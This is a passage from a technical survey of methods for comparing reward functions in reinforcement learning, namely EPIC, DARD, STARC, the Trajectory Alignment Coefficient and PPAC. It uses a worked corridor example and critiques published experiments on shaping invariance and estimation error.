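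EPIC was also fast. A quick version made 25 comparisons on this task in 17 seconds, with 95% confidence intervals no wider than about 0.023. The search took more than eight hours, and training agents on the rewards with only three seeds took about four hours.

### DARD

EPIC's random states S and S' are independent, so its canonical form uses rewards for steps that may be impossible. The corridor has 18 combinations of state, action and next state, but only 6 can happen. To compute EPIC, one would have to decide what reward candidate 4 gives for choosing to stay in A but arriving in B, or for moving from A straight to G, because the candidate table doesn't include rewards for these steps.

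A neural network will return some number for such a step, but the number may be meaningless. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, give the example of a home robot that teleports across a room. Nothing like this appears in the data from which a reward is learned, so the learned value is likely to be arbitrary. Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance or DARD, uses a model of the environment's transitions to choose more realistic steps:

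C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + E[γR(s', U, S'') − R(s, U, S') − γR(S', U, S'')]

The formula resembles EPIC's, but S' is now a state the agent could reach from s, and S'' is one it could reach from s'. Under shaping, the first three terms add γ²Φ(S'') − γΦ(S') on average, because the potentials of s and s' cancel as before, and the last term subtracts the same amount. DARD then uses the same Pearson distance as EPIC.

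The last term may still include impossible steps, because the model draws S'' from s' and not from S'. For the step from A to B in the corridor, S' is A or B, while S'' is B after staying and G after moving forward. The last term then averages over four combinations, two of which are impossible (staying in A but arriving in B, and moving forward from A straight to G). Wulfe and colleagues accept this because such steps are still much closer to real ones than those in EPIC are.

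The experiments tested DARD in two simulated tasks and were repeated in full with five random seeds. In Bouncing Balls, an agent steers to a goal among moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm reaches for a target. The rewards included a shaped copy of the true reward and a version of this copy that returned random noise on impossible steps. Two more were learned by regression on the shaped reward, one from real transitions only and the other from shuffled pairs of states like those EPIC uses. The last was learned from comparisons between trajectories. The table gives each reward's distance from the true reward, with a random policy supplying the coverage distribution, and the true return of agents trained on it.

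| Reward | Balls: DARD | Balls: EPIC | Balls: return | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.6 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Shaped copy | 0 | 0 | 12.0 | 0 | 0 | 78.4 |
| Shaped copy with noise on impossible steps | 0 | 0.642 | 12.2 | 0 | 0.529 | 83.4 |
| Regression, shuffled pairs | 0.012 | 0.014 | 11.9 | 0.031 | 0.027 | 80.4 |
| Regression, real transitions | 0.028 | 0.690 | 12.0 | 0.050 | 0.182 | 82.3 |
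| Trajectory comparisons | 0.110 | 0.697 | 10.8 | 0.064 | 0.165 | 32.8 |

The two regression rewards produced agents of about the same quality, but in Bouncing Balls EPIC gave one a distance of 0.014 and the other 0.690. The larger distance comes from steps that were not in the second reward's training data and that no agent could take. In Reacher, EPIC ranked the reward learned from trajectory comparisons above the regression on real transitions, although agents trained on the comparison-based reward earned less than half as much.

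DARD ranked these two rewards correctly, but their distances differed by only 0.014, even though return fell from 82.3 with one to 32.8 with the other. This supports using DARD to order rewards, but not to predict how much return an agent will lose.

In Bouncing Balls, agents trained on the shaped copy earned 12.0, while those trained on the true reward earned 9.6. Neither distance can reflect this difference, because both are zero between these two rewards. In a further test with 128 random rewards in Reacher, larger DARD distances generally went with lower returns, but some rewards close to the true one still produced poor agents. Wulfe and colleagues explain that these rewards were mostly sparse, and that earlier experiments suggested agents would do well on them with more training.

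DARD judges each step relative to nearby steps, so if these all have almost the same reward, small errors in a learned reward can dominate the comparison. In the point-mass maze with random coverage, the DARD distance for a regression reward was 0.195, while the EPIC distance was 0.015. When Wulfe and colleagues made each time step five times longer, so that nearby steps differed more, the DARD distance fell to 0.016. They give no bound on regret.

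### STARC

Skalse and colleagues define a whole family of distances, called STARC for Standardised Reward Comparison. They ask what a canonical form, a measure of size and a distance must satisfy for the three-step recipe to work in a given environment. The canonical form c must meet three conditions:

- It is linear, so the canonical form of a sum of rewards is the sum of their canonical forms.
- c(R) differs from R only by shaping and redistribution over next states.
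- Two rewards have the same canonical form if and only if they differ only by shaping and redistribution.

The score then divides c(R) by its norm n(c(R)), where n can be any norm. A norm is a measure of length that is zero only for the zero reward, doubles when the reward doubles, and obeys the triangle inequality. If c(R) is zero everywhere, the score leaves it unchanged. The final distance can be any metric that always lies between two fixed positive multiples of the distance given by some norm.

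Their simplest canonical form uses a fixed policy π, which can be any policy at all:

c(R)(s, a, s') = E[R(s, a, S') − V(s) + γV(S')]

V is the value of π under the reward R, and the average is over the states S' that action a leads to. The right-hand side is Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage of the action under π. The potential cancels because shaping lowers Q and V by the same amount.

The average over next states also removes redistribution, which EPIC and DARD have no step designed to remove.

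As a result, a STARC distance is zero if and only if the two rewards rank all policies in the same order in that environment. Skalse and colleagues also prove bounds on regret in both directions. Let J₁(π) be a policy's expected return under the reference reward, and suppose that the candidate rates policy π₂ at least as highly as π₁. Then

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d

where d is the STARC distance, max J₁ and min J₁ are the best and worst expected returns of any policy, and U is a constant that doesn't depend on the two rewards. There is also a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies, the loss is at least L × (max J₁ − min J₁) × d. A small distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for a small worst-case loss.

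The upper bound covers any change from one policy to another that scores higher under the candidate reward, so it also applies when training stops before the agent finds an optimal policy. Gleave and colleagues argue that no lower bound can hold in arbitrary environments. STARC's lower bound is consistent with this because STARC uses the transition probabilities of one environment. If the agent's actions in that environment don't affect its rewards or next state, all advantages and all STARC distances are zero.

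Any two distances with both guarantees stay within constant multiples of each other, so Skalse and colleagues conclude that one shouldn't expect to improve on STARC substantially. This is true of the general form of the guarantee, but their own experiment suggests that the constants can still matter a lot in practice.

The STARC paper generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, compared 49,152 pairs of rewards using 223 different measures, and calculated each measure's correlation with the regret of the optimal policies. With Euclidean lengths and distances, the correlation was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for STARC using the advantage under a random policy. Using sums of absolute values instead of Euclidean lengths raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. The advantage form did better than EPIC's form in 40 of 42 combinations of length and distance.

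The choice of norm had an even larger effect on EPIC's canonical form. One combination based on largest absolute values reduced its correlation from 0.778 to 0.052. The experiment is good evidence for STARC when the environment is known and small enough to compute everything directly. It doesn't test how well a distance carries over to a different environment, and EPIC was designed to carry over.

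### The case against EPIC and DARD, and what they still offer

Skalse and colleagues object that EPIC's bound compares the loss with the size of the reward function rather than with the range of returns the agent can obtain. A reward function can be large because it assigns large values to steps that never happen.

In the corridor, suppose one reward gives 0.001 for moving from B to the goal and another gives -0.001, while both give 1 for jumping from A straight to the goal. The jump is impossible, so an agent should go to the goal under the first reward and avoid it under the second. If the coverage distribution includes the jump, the jump dominates both rewards and the EPIC distance between them is very small. Skalse and colleagues prove that such pairs exist in every environment, so EPIC can't have the kind of upper bound that STARC has.

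They also show that EPIC can separate rewards that always rank policies the same way. Suppose that one action can lead to X or Y. One reward gives 1 for X and 0.1 for Y, the other gives 0.1 for X and 1 for Y, and both give 0 for anything else. Whatever the transition probabilities are, policies score higher under both rewards if they take this action more often and sooner, unless it never leads to X or Y, in which case both rewards are always zero. The two rewards therefore produce the same ranking, but their EPIC distance is positive.

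The argument for EPIC is that it can be computed without knowing the environment. In another building, the jump from A to the goal might be possible, and the most valuable thing to do would then be the same under both rewards in the first example. Skalse and colleagues reply that the user can use the transition probabilities of whatever environment they want to evaluate. This works if the user knows that environment or can sample from it. If the user doesn't know where the agent will run, EPIC is the safer choice, because it doesn't ignore redistribution. Skalse and colleagues describe versions of STARC that don't depend on the transitions, but these have weaker guarantees.

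They criticize DARD's canonical form. The last term in the formula depends on s and s' jointly, which a shaping term can't do, so the transformed reward is not generally a shaped version of the original. It is unclear whether the transformed reward ranks policies in the same order as the original, or whether two rewards with the same transformed version must be equivalent. Applying the transformation twice can also give a different result from applying it once.

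Skalse and colleagues add a counterexample with three states that the agent always visits in a fixed cycle. In it, two rewards are zero on every possible step but differ on impossible ones, and DARD assigns them a positive distance. The example works only if the coverage distribution includes impossible steps. Wulfe and colleagues used recorded transitions, on which both transformed rewards would be zero. The criticism still applies in a weaker form, because the last term can involve impossible steps even when all the recorded steps are real, as in the corridor.

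DARD's practical benefit is that it stays close to the reward's training data without estimating long-run values. STARC's advantage form uses only possible steps, but it needs those values, which must be estimated in a large environment.

### How an invariance on paper can fail in practice

Shaping can still cancel when EPIC and DARD are estimated from samples. Gleave and colleagues approximate the averages with one batch of random states and actions, which they use for every transition. With m as the average potential in that batch, the potentials of s and s' still cancel exactly, and any remainder is the same for every transition, so Pearson correlation ignores it. Wulfe and colleagues note that their proof for DARD makes no assumptions about its transition model, so a reward and its shaped copy are at distance 0 even when the model is badly wrong.

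This protection requires the two rewards to differ by exact shaping on every step that the method uses. A reward learned from a shaped target meets this condition at best on its training data. The shaped copy with noise on impossible steps fails the condition only on steps that no agent can take, yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was still 0.642 in Bouncing Balls.

The same mismatch makes estimates less stable. Wulfe and colleagues drew 100 data sets at each of several sizes and measured how much the distances varied. EPIC distances varied more than DARD distances for the reward learned from real transitions, and less for the one learned from shuffled pairs. For noisy versions of the true reward, they varied about equally.

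A poor transition model can also hide a real difference between rewards. If a model of road traffic never predicts a collision, two rewards that disagree only about collisions may look equivalent. DARD can still detect the disagreement if the recorded transitions include collisions, so a dataset that covers a wide range of transitions gives some protection.

STARC is more exposed to estimation error when it uses advantages. For large environments, Skalse and colleagues suggest training a neural network to estimate V for the fixed policy. If the estimate is off by e(s) in each state, the canonical form is off by the average of γe(S') − e(s). This error is a shaping term, so it reintroduces some of the shaping that the canonical form is supposed to remove.

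Their test in a continuous version of Reacher shows how large the combined errors can be. They compared the true reward with four others, using a distance that runs from 0 (equivalent rewards) to 2 (opposite rewards).

| Reward compared with the true one | Expected relation | Estimated distance |
|---|---|---|
| True reward with random shaping | Equivalent | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less valuable target | Similar | 1.26 |
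| Random | Unrelated | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | Opposite | 1.71 |

The estimates are in the right order, but the equivalent reward is almost halfway to the opposite end of the scale. Skalse and colleagues attribute this mostly to the final step, which adds up absolute differences. Positive and negative errors can't cancel, so noise always pushes equivalent rewards apart. They consider this acceptable for ranking rewards, but it is a serious problem for anyone checking whether a particular reward is equivalent to the reference. In a later test, in 2026, STARC also scored a shaped reward as different.

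### The corridor under STARC

We can calculate a STARC distance exactly in the corridor if we treat G as a state that the agent never leaves and where it gets no further reward. We use the advantage under the policy "always forward" as the canonical form, since any fixed policy is allowed. We divide each set of advantages by its Euclidean length and take half the Euclidean distance between the results, so that the score runs from 0 to 1. Euclidean length is a norm, and halving the distance only changes it by a constant factor, so all the conditions hold.

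Moving forward always has an advantage of zero here, because it is what the policy does anyway. Only the two "stay" actions matter.

| Reward | Stay in A | Stay in B | Distance from the sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sparse | −0.09 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2. Shaped, Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 | −0.09 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3. Shaped, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 0 | −0.09 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Sparse, multiplied by 10 | −0.9 | −1 | 0 |
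| 4. Sparse plus 0.2 per stay in A | 0.11 | −0.1 | 0.71 |
| Sparse plus 0.05 per stay in A | −0.04 | −0.1 | 0.18 |
| Sparse plus 0.2 per step | 0.072 | 0.08 | 1 |

For candidate 4, the policy still goes straight to the goal, so V(A) remains 0.9. Staying in A once has a Q-value of 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.01, so its advantage is 0.11. Dividing each reward's two "stay" advantages by their length gives about (−0.67, −0.74) for the sparse reward and (0.74, −0.67) for candidate 4. These vectors are almost at right angles, which gives a distance of about 0.71. Multiplying any of the rewards by a positive number would multiply its advantages and their length equally, so the distances would not change.

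The smaller bonus of 0.05 doesn't change the optimal policy, but it still gets a distance of 0.18 because it makes staying in A less bad relative to staying in B. Adding 0.2 to every step gives the maximum distance of 1. The resulting reward's advantages are exactly −0.8 times those of the sparse reward, so it reverses the order of all policies. EPIC would miss this change if it treated the 0.2 as a constant on all transitions.

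The distances for rewards that aren't equivalent depend on the chosen policy. With "always stay" as the fixed policy, candidate 4's distance would be about 0.53 instead of 0.71, while the equivalent rewards would remain at zero. A distance of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean the same thing in every version of STARC.

Estimation errors matter even in this tiny example. Suppose we estimate V(B) as 1.1 instead of 1 for candidate 1 but calculate everything correctly for the reference. The advantages of moving forward are then 0.09 in A and −0.1 in B instead of zero, and the distance between the sparse reward and itself comes out as about 0.37. A 10% error in one value has such a large effect because the advantages are only about a tenth as large as the values.

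Without such errors, candidate 3 gets the same perfect score as the sparse reward and candidate 2. But under candidate 3, the first step towards the goal gives a reward of −1, while staying in A gives −0.1, so an agent that hasn't yet learned what follows has a reason to stay. Any method that cancels the potential exactly will miss this problem, and whether a score should reflect it depends on what the score is for.

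## Can rankings of behaviour do the same without a true reward?

EPIC, DARD and STARC need a reference reward. When nobody has one, a person may still be able to watch a few runs and tell which are better, and we can then check whether a candidate reward ranks them the same way. Shaping and rescaling preserve the order of complete runs from the same state, so a score based on order should not change under either, even without a canonical form.

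### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues turned this idea into a score called the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks a set of trajectories, or compares only some pairs of them. The candidate reward ranks the same pairs by discounted return, so the coefficient depends on the discount factor as well as the reward. Kendall's tau-b, a standard measure of agreement between two rankings, then gives the score:

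(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ties, and Y₀ is the number that only the person ties. The score runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Without ties, the score is the share of pairs in agreement minus the share in disagreement.

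The person can also rank distributions over trajectories, and the reward ranks these by expected return. The paper's example is a car that can drive safely, stay parked or crash, for returns of 10, 0 and −50. A fourth option is a gamble that ends in safe driving 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Most people would rather leave the car parked. The two rankings disagree on this pair and agree on the other five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If the reward had given the gamble and parking the same expected return, the coefficient would be 5/√(6 × 5), or about 0.91.

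Suppose a person ranks four runs from A in the corridor by how soon they reach the goal. One goes straight there, one stays in A once before leaving, one stays twice, and one stays forever.

| Reward | Straight | One stay | Two stays | Stay forever | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sparse | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 | 1 |
| 2. Shaped, Φ(A) = 0.9, Φ(B) = 1 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.17 | −0.9 | 1 |
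| 3. Shaped, Φ(A) = 1, Φ(B) = 0 | −0.1 | −0.19 | −0.27 | −1 | 1 |
| 4. Sparse plus 0.2 per stay in A | 0.9 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 2 | −1 |
| Sparse plus 0.05 per stay in A | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.5 | 1 |

The coefficient treats the three equivalent rewards alike and gives candidate 4 the worst possible score. But it also gives a perfect score to the bonus of 0.05, which has a STARC distance of 0.18. That perfect score depends on which runs the person ranked. Suppose we replace the run that stays once in A with a run that moves to B, stays there once and then finishes. Under the small bonus, the new run earns 0.81, while the run that stays twice in A earns 0.82 despite reaching the goal later. One of the six pairs is now in the wrong order, and the score falls to 0.67.

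### Runs must start in the same place

Shaping lowers a run's return by the potential of its first state. Muslimani and colleagues use this to prove that the coefficient is guaranteed not to change under shaping if and only if the two distributions in every compared pair have the same distribution of starting states.

In the corridor, shaping can completely reverse a ranking. Suppose one run goes from B straight to the goal and another starts in A and stays there forever. The sparse reward gives them 1 and 0, and anyone would prefer the first run. If we add shaping with a potential of 2 in B and 0 elsewhere, the run from B earns 1 − 2 = −1, while the run in A still earns 0. If this is the only pair, the coefficient drops from 1 to −1, even though the shaped reward has the same optimal policy. The general proof likewise raises the potential in the states where one distribution starts more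 often until this outweighs the difference in return.

Estimating an expected return from a few runs can cause the same trouble when starts are random. Suppose two policies each get ten runs, and by chance seven of the first policy's runs start in B but only three of the second's do. With the potential above, shaping lowers the first policy's average return by 1.4 and the second's by 0.6. This difference of 0.8 is due only to chance, and it is large in a corridor where no run earns more than 1 under the sparse reward.

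The condition applies to each pair separately, so a person can compare runs from A with each other and runs from B with each other. Tau-b doesn't need a complete ranking. Muslimani and colleagues took a simpler precaution in their experiment by collecting all the ranked trajectories from one fixed starting state.

The theorem also assumes that runs never end. The test task cuts runs off after 200 steps and uses a discount factor of 0.99, so about 13% of the last state's potential would remain in the return. The proof of invariance to added constants relies on the same assumption, and that invariance can also fail when some runs end sooner than others.

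### Does the coefficient help people choose a reward?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners on Hungry-Thirsty, a 4 × 4 grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it aims to spend as many steps as possible without hunger. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, presented as a domain expert's. They then compared several pairs of reward functions and chose the one in each pair that fitted the ranking better. The ranking came from the task's own measure of success, so it contained no human error.

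Each participant made four choices under each of three conditions. When they saw only the reward functions, they picked the better one 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw a chart comparing the rankings as well. Their average reported mental workload, on a seven-point scale, was 3.19 without the coefficient and 1.96 with it. They seemed to decide faster, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the measured times did not include the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories.

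A reward counted as better if agents trained on it had a higher final return and a larger area under the learning curve, both measured by time without hunger. Both measures were averages over three learning algorithms with many settings. Shaping can change how quickly an agent learns, and therefore the area under the curve. The coefficient can't reflect such a change, so in principle it could have been a poor guide to that area.

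The study did not test this, because the two measures ranked the same reward higher in all 12 pairs. The choices were also mostly between a reward that worked fairly well and one that failed. In 11 of the pairs, agents trained on the worse reward were free of hunger for fewer than 2 of the 200 steps, compared with about 30 to 52 steps for the better one.

Some of the failures do seem to be failures of guidance. In four of the pairs, the worse reward gives 1 for each step without hunger, 0.2 for each step hungry but not thirsty, and −0.05 for each step both hungry and thirsty. The best policy for the task avoids hunger for about 96 of 200 steps, which would earn at least 96 − 104 × 0.05, or about 91 before discounting. An agent that never eats can earn at most 40. Discounting at 0.99 is unlikely to close that gap, so the reward favours eating over starving. Yet agents trained on it avoided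 hunger for only 1.6 steps on average.

A ranking can still expose this kind of problem if it includes imperfect behaviour. Under the same reward, a run in which the agent is free of hunger for 29 steps, and otherwise hungry and thirsty, earns about 20. A run in which the agent is free of hunger for only one step but never thirsty earns about 41. The reward ranks these two runs the wrong way round, which could easily mislead an agent that hasn't yet learned to eat regularly. The coefficient can therefore detect some obstacles to learning, but only those that change the order of behaviours, so it can't detect an obstacle created by shaping.

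In a second study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) had 11 practitioners set the eight weights of a reward instead of choosing between two finished rewards. The reward was for Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to touch down on a pad. This time the preferences came from a person, one of the researchers, who had compared 148 pairs of video clips. All participants could see the returns their weights gave to both runs in each pair, and six of them also saw the coefficient.

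Agents trained on these six participants' rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five participants. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.042), but the groups were tiny and the standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points. One reward that always worked and four that never did would give the second group's mean and standard error. The result suggests that a single number is easier to work with than a long list of returns, but it is weaker evidence about how large the benefit is.

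### Generating a ranking from good and bad examples

Wang and colleagues argue that pairwise comparisons are too coarse to separate a good reward from a fairly good one. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, or PPAC, starts from pairs of trajectories in which one is preferred and both begin in the same state. It then creates policies of intermediate quality and checks how the candidate reward ranks them. The method assumes that all the preferred trajectories come from one expert policy, which is optimal under the unknown true reward, and that all the rejected ones come from one worse policy. It has five steps:

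1. Estimate the expert's Q-values, Q_E(s, a), from the preferred trajectories, using an existing imitation learning algorithm.
2. Train a first policy to copy the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve this policy repeatedly by shifting probability towards actions with high expert Q-values, and keep K policies that are roughly evenly spaced in estimated value.
4. Run each of these policies several times from the first state of each pair, and rank them by their average return under the candidate reward.
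5. Compare this ranking with the order in which the policies were generated, and average the result over all pairs.

The update in the third step multiplies the probability of each action by exp(Â(s, a)/α), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Â(s, a) is Q_E(s, a) minus the current policy's average of Q_E in that state. A smaller α gives larger steps. In the corridor with α = 0.1, a policy that initially moves forward from A half the time would do so with probabilities of 0.71, 0.86, 0.94 and 0.97 after the first four updates.

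The last step compares the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which falls more the further a policy is from its proper place. With five policies, swapping two neighbours gives a correlation of 0.9, while swapping the best and the worst gives −0.6.

For the five corridor policies, the sparse reward and its shaped versions would score 1 under PPAC. Candidate 4 would score −1 because its returns fall from 0.93 to 0.90 as the policies move forward more often. The bonus of 0.05 also gets a perfect score, so more policies don't always reveal a small difference.

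Wang and colleagues state that each update improves the policy's true value from every state, which would make the generated order trustworthy. But this isn't true in general, because Q_E assumes that the expert takes over after the next action. Suppose the agent in the corridor can also leave by a door, which ends the episode with a reward of 0.5 from A and 0 from B. The expert always moves forward, so its Q-values in A are 0.9 for moving forward and 0.5 for leaving. Suppose also that a poor policy moves forward half the time in A but only 1% of the time in B. An update with α = 1 raises these probabilities to about 60% and 2.7%. The agent now collects the 0.5 less often but still almost always leaves from B with nothing, so its expected return from A drops from 0.25 to 0.22.

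Repeated updates would eventually fix this policy, and the paper reports that values rose consistently in its experiments. But the generated order needs checking, especially if the rejected behaviour is very poor. The paper also acknowledges that the order becomes unreliable when there are too few trajectories to estimate the expert's Q-values well.

PPAC meets the start-state condition because all the policies it compares start from the same state. Wang and colleagues claim that it is invariant to shaping, positive rescaling and added constants. As before, the claim about shaping holds only if no potential is left over when a run stops. The claim about constants holds only if runs are of equal length.

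### What the PPAC experiments found

The experiments used two simulated tasks. In DoorKey, an agent in a grid has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. In HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot has to run forward. Wang and colleagues compared the true reward with a shaped copy, two versions with a small or large bonus for an unrelated second goal, and an uninformative reward. They intended the shaped copy to score about the same as the true reward and the others to score progressively worse.

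The experiments compare PPAC with STARC, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC in the tables) and two variants of PPAC. One variant gets its policies by adding increasing noise to a copy of the expert, and the other by saving policies at several points during imitation learning. The tables show STARC distance with a minus sign because a larger distance means a worse reward. The DoorKey results are averages over ten random layouts.

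| DoorKey | Negative STARC | TAC | PPAC, noise | PPAC, imitation | PPAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Shaped copy | −1.32 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Small second goal | −1.66 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.64 |
| Large second goal | −1.73 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Constant | −1.60 | −1 | −0.91 | −0.94 | −0.94 |

| HalfCheetah | Negative STARC | TAC | PPAC, noise | PPAC, imitation | PPAC |
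|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Shaped copy | −0.67 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small second goal | −0.25 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| Large second goal | −0.81 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Random | −1.89 | −1 | −0.95 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

PPAC is the only score that gives the expected pattern in both tasks. It rates the shaped copy the same as the true reward and clearly separates the two second-goal rewards. But the test covers two tasks with five rewards each, and the tables give no measure of uncertainty.

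The comparison with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient is not very informative, because the coefficient was computed only on pairs of expert and mediocre trajectories, five per layout in DoorKey and 50 in HalfCheetah. Almost any sensible reward scores the expert's run higher, so four of the five rewards got a perfect score. Muslimani and colleagues recommend ranking a diverse set of trajectories for this reason. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026) used the coefficient on trajectories from throughout training, ranked by the environment's own reward instead of by a person. The coefficient ranged from −0.01 to 0.88 across five learning methods and three tasks. PPAC's advantage may therefore come mostly from having intermediate behaviour to rank. Wang and colleagues could have tested this by computing both scores on the same generated policies.

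A constant reward should give no information about which policy is better, but PPAC scored it −0.94 in DoorKey. This is probably because episodes end at the goal, so slower policies collect a positive constant more often. If so, adding a large enough constant to the true reward would also push its score towards −0.94, and PPAC's claimed invariance to added constants would fail in the paper's own test task.

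The random reward in HalfCheetah scored −0.93, although one would expect an unrelated reward to score near zero. Multiplying it by −1 would reverse its ranking and give a score of 0.93, higher than the score of the true reward with a small second goal. PPAC's policies all lie on one path from bad to good, so a reward that happens to rise steadily along that path can score well even if it has little to do with the task.

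### Why did STARC penalize the shaped copy?

By definition, the STARC distance between a reward and its shaped copy is zero. The distances of 1.32 and 0.67 must therefore come from how Wang and colleagues estimated the distance, or from shaping that didn't meet the conditions of the theorem. In HalfCheetah, the estimated distance from the true reward was even larger for the shaped copy than for the copy with a small second goal.

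They describe STARC as unbounded and say that this makes its values hard to interpret, but it is bounded under Skalse and colleagues' definition. Every canonical form is scaled to a length of 1 or stays at 0, so by the triangle inequality the distance is at most 2 if the last step uses the same norm. All the values in the tables are within this limit. The shaped copy in DoorKey is about two thirds of the way to the maximum, which is a large error.

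Errors in the estimated V-values are a plausible cause. DoorKey may be harder than Reacher, where the estimated distance of a shaped copy was 0.90. DoorKey's true reward is zero until the agent reaches the goal, so even small errors can be large relative to the canonical form. The reward at the goal also depends on how many steps the agent has taken. An ordinary picture of the grid doesn't show this, so a network given only the picture can't estimate V exactly. Not setting the potential to zero at the end of an episode would also cause an error.

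The results are good evidence that a careful team can fail to achieve STARC's invariance in practice, but they aren't evidence against the invariance itself. Anyone who uses an estimated STARC distance can check for this problem by applying random shaping to the reference reward and estimating the distance between the original and shaped versions. In DoorKey, that estimate would have been 1.32, so the method could not have identified a reward equivalent to the true one.

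In DoorKey, the PPAC variants also gave the shaped copy and the true reward different scores. The noise variant gave them 0.91 and 0.83, respectively, and the imitation variant gave them 0.91 and 0.94. Exact shaping would have produced identical scores if both rewards had been evaluated on the same complete runs. The differences could come from drawing new runs for each reward or from shaping potential left over at the end of a run.

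### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking of individual trajectories shows which are better but not by how much. In the driving example, changing the return of a crash from −50 to −1 or −1,000 would not change the order of the three basic outcomes. But these rewards could lead to very different driving if some risk of a crash is unavoidable.

Ranking distributions recovers part of this information. If safe driving is worth 10 and parking 0, the gamble is worse than parking only when a crash is worth less than −90. So when a person prefers to stay parked, we learn something about how bad a crash is compared with a successful trip. Ranking gambles with different odds would narrow this down, although people may find it hard to judge a distribution in which a crash is very rare.

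Muslimani and colleagues bring size back in another way. Their Soft-TAC, which they use to train reward models, replaces the count of agreeing pairs with the average of

y × tanh(α(G₁ − G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two runs, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first run and −1 otherwise. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so a larger difference in the right direction earns more credit, up to a limit. Shaping still cancels when both runs start in the same state, but rescaling no longer does, because multiplying the reward by 10 has the same effect as multiplying α by 10. Soft-TAC becomes the ordinary coefficient again as α goes to infinity.

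Rankings also leave out any behaviour that nobody sampled. Muslimani and colleagues tested the effect of this in Hungry-Thirsty by scoring 54 reward functions on small sets of trajectories and on a full set of 1,200. Scores from 12 trajectories had an average rank correlation of 0.83 with those from the full set, and scores from 25 had one of 0.93. This is encouraging, but the task is small, and each of its reward functions consists of four numbers. The test also compares the coefficient only with its own value on more trajectories, not with the performance of trained agents.

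The coefficient did less well in a harder setting. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write reward functions for a racing game and a version of the coefficient to discard poor ones before training. The preferences came from a model that judged driving data and video. Ma and colleagues later checked how often the coefficient predicted which of two rewards would produce the agent that this model preferred. Its predictions were clearly better than chance only with about 100 preferences or more. The main experiment had collected at most 40, so they conclude that the filter probably did little to improve their results. Their version also compares average rewards over parts of a race, so shaping can change the score.

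The same experiment suggests how much a score can depend on whose preferences it uses. People who knew the game agreed with each other on about 79% of pairs. A reward that perfectly matched one person's preferences would score about 0.57 against those of another person who agreed with the first at this rate. A coefficient well below 1 may therefore reflect disagreement between people as well as a flaw in the reward.

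## How much does shaping change learning?

Scores that ignore shaping are the same for the sparse reward and candidates 2 and 3, but agents can learn from these rewards at very different speeds. In the corridor, a simple greedy learner stays in A at most once under candidate 2. Under candidate 3, it can go straight to the goal on its first run, then stay in A 14 times on its second run before moving forward.

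### Shaping works like different starting values

This learner uses Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimated Q-value for every action in every state. After a step from s to s' with reward r, it updates one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α(r + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a))

The bracket is the error in the old estimate, and the learning rate α sets how much of it to correct.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two learners that keep tables of Q-values. One receives shaped rewards, while the other receives the original rewards but starts with its estimates in each state raised by that state's potential, Φ(s). He proved that if both go through the same steps, their tables change by the same amounts.

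The proof is by induction. Suppose the changes have been equal so far, so the unshaped learner's estimates are still higher by Φ(s) in every state s. On the next step, shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the shaped learner's reward, and so to its error. The unshaped learner's error gains the same amount, because its best estimate in s' is higher by Φ(s'), which adds γΦ(s'), and its old estimate in s is higher by Φ(s), which subtracts Φ(s). The two errors are therefore equal, and so are the updates.

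The learners also behave alike if they choose actions using only the differences between Q-values in a state, because Φ(s) shifts all of those Q-values equally. The greedy rule, which picks the action with the highest Q-value, meets this condition, as do its most common randomized variants.

Candidate 3 therefore has the same effect as the sparse reward with initial estimates of 1 in A and 0 in B. The optimal values are 0.9 in A and 1 in B, so the initial estimates are slightly too high in A and far too low in B. Suppose α is 0.5 and the first run goes straight to the goal. Moving from A to B lowers the estimate for that action from 1 to 0.5, because the estimate in B is still 0. The estimate for staying is still 1, and each stay lowers it by only 5%. A greedy agent therefore stays 14 times before the estimate drops below 0.5.

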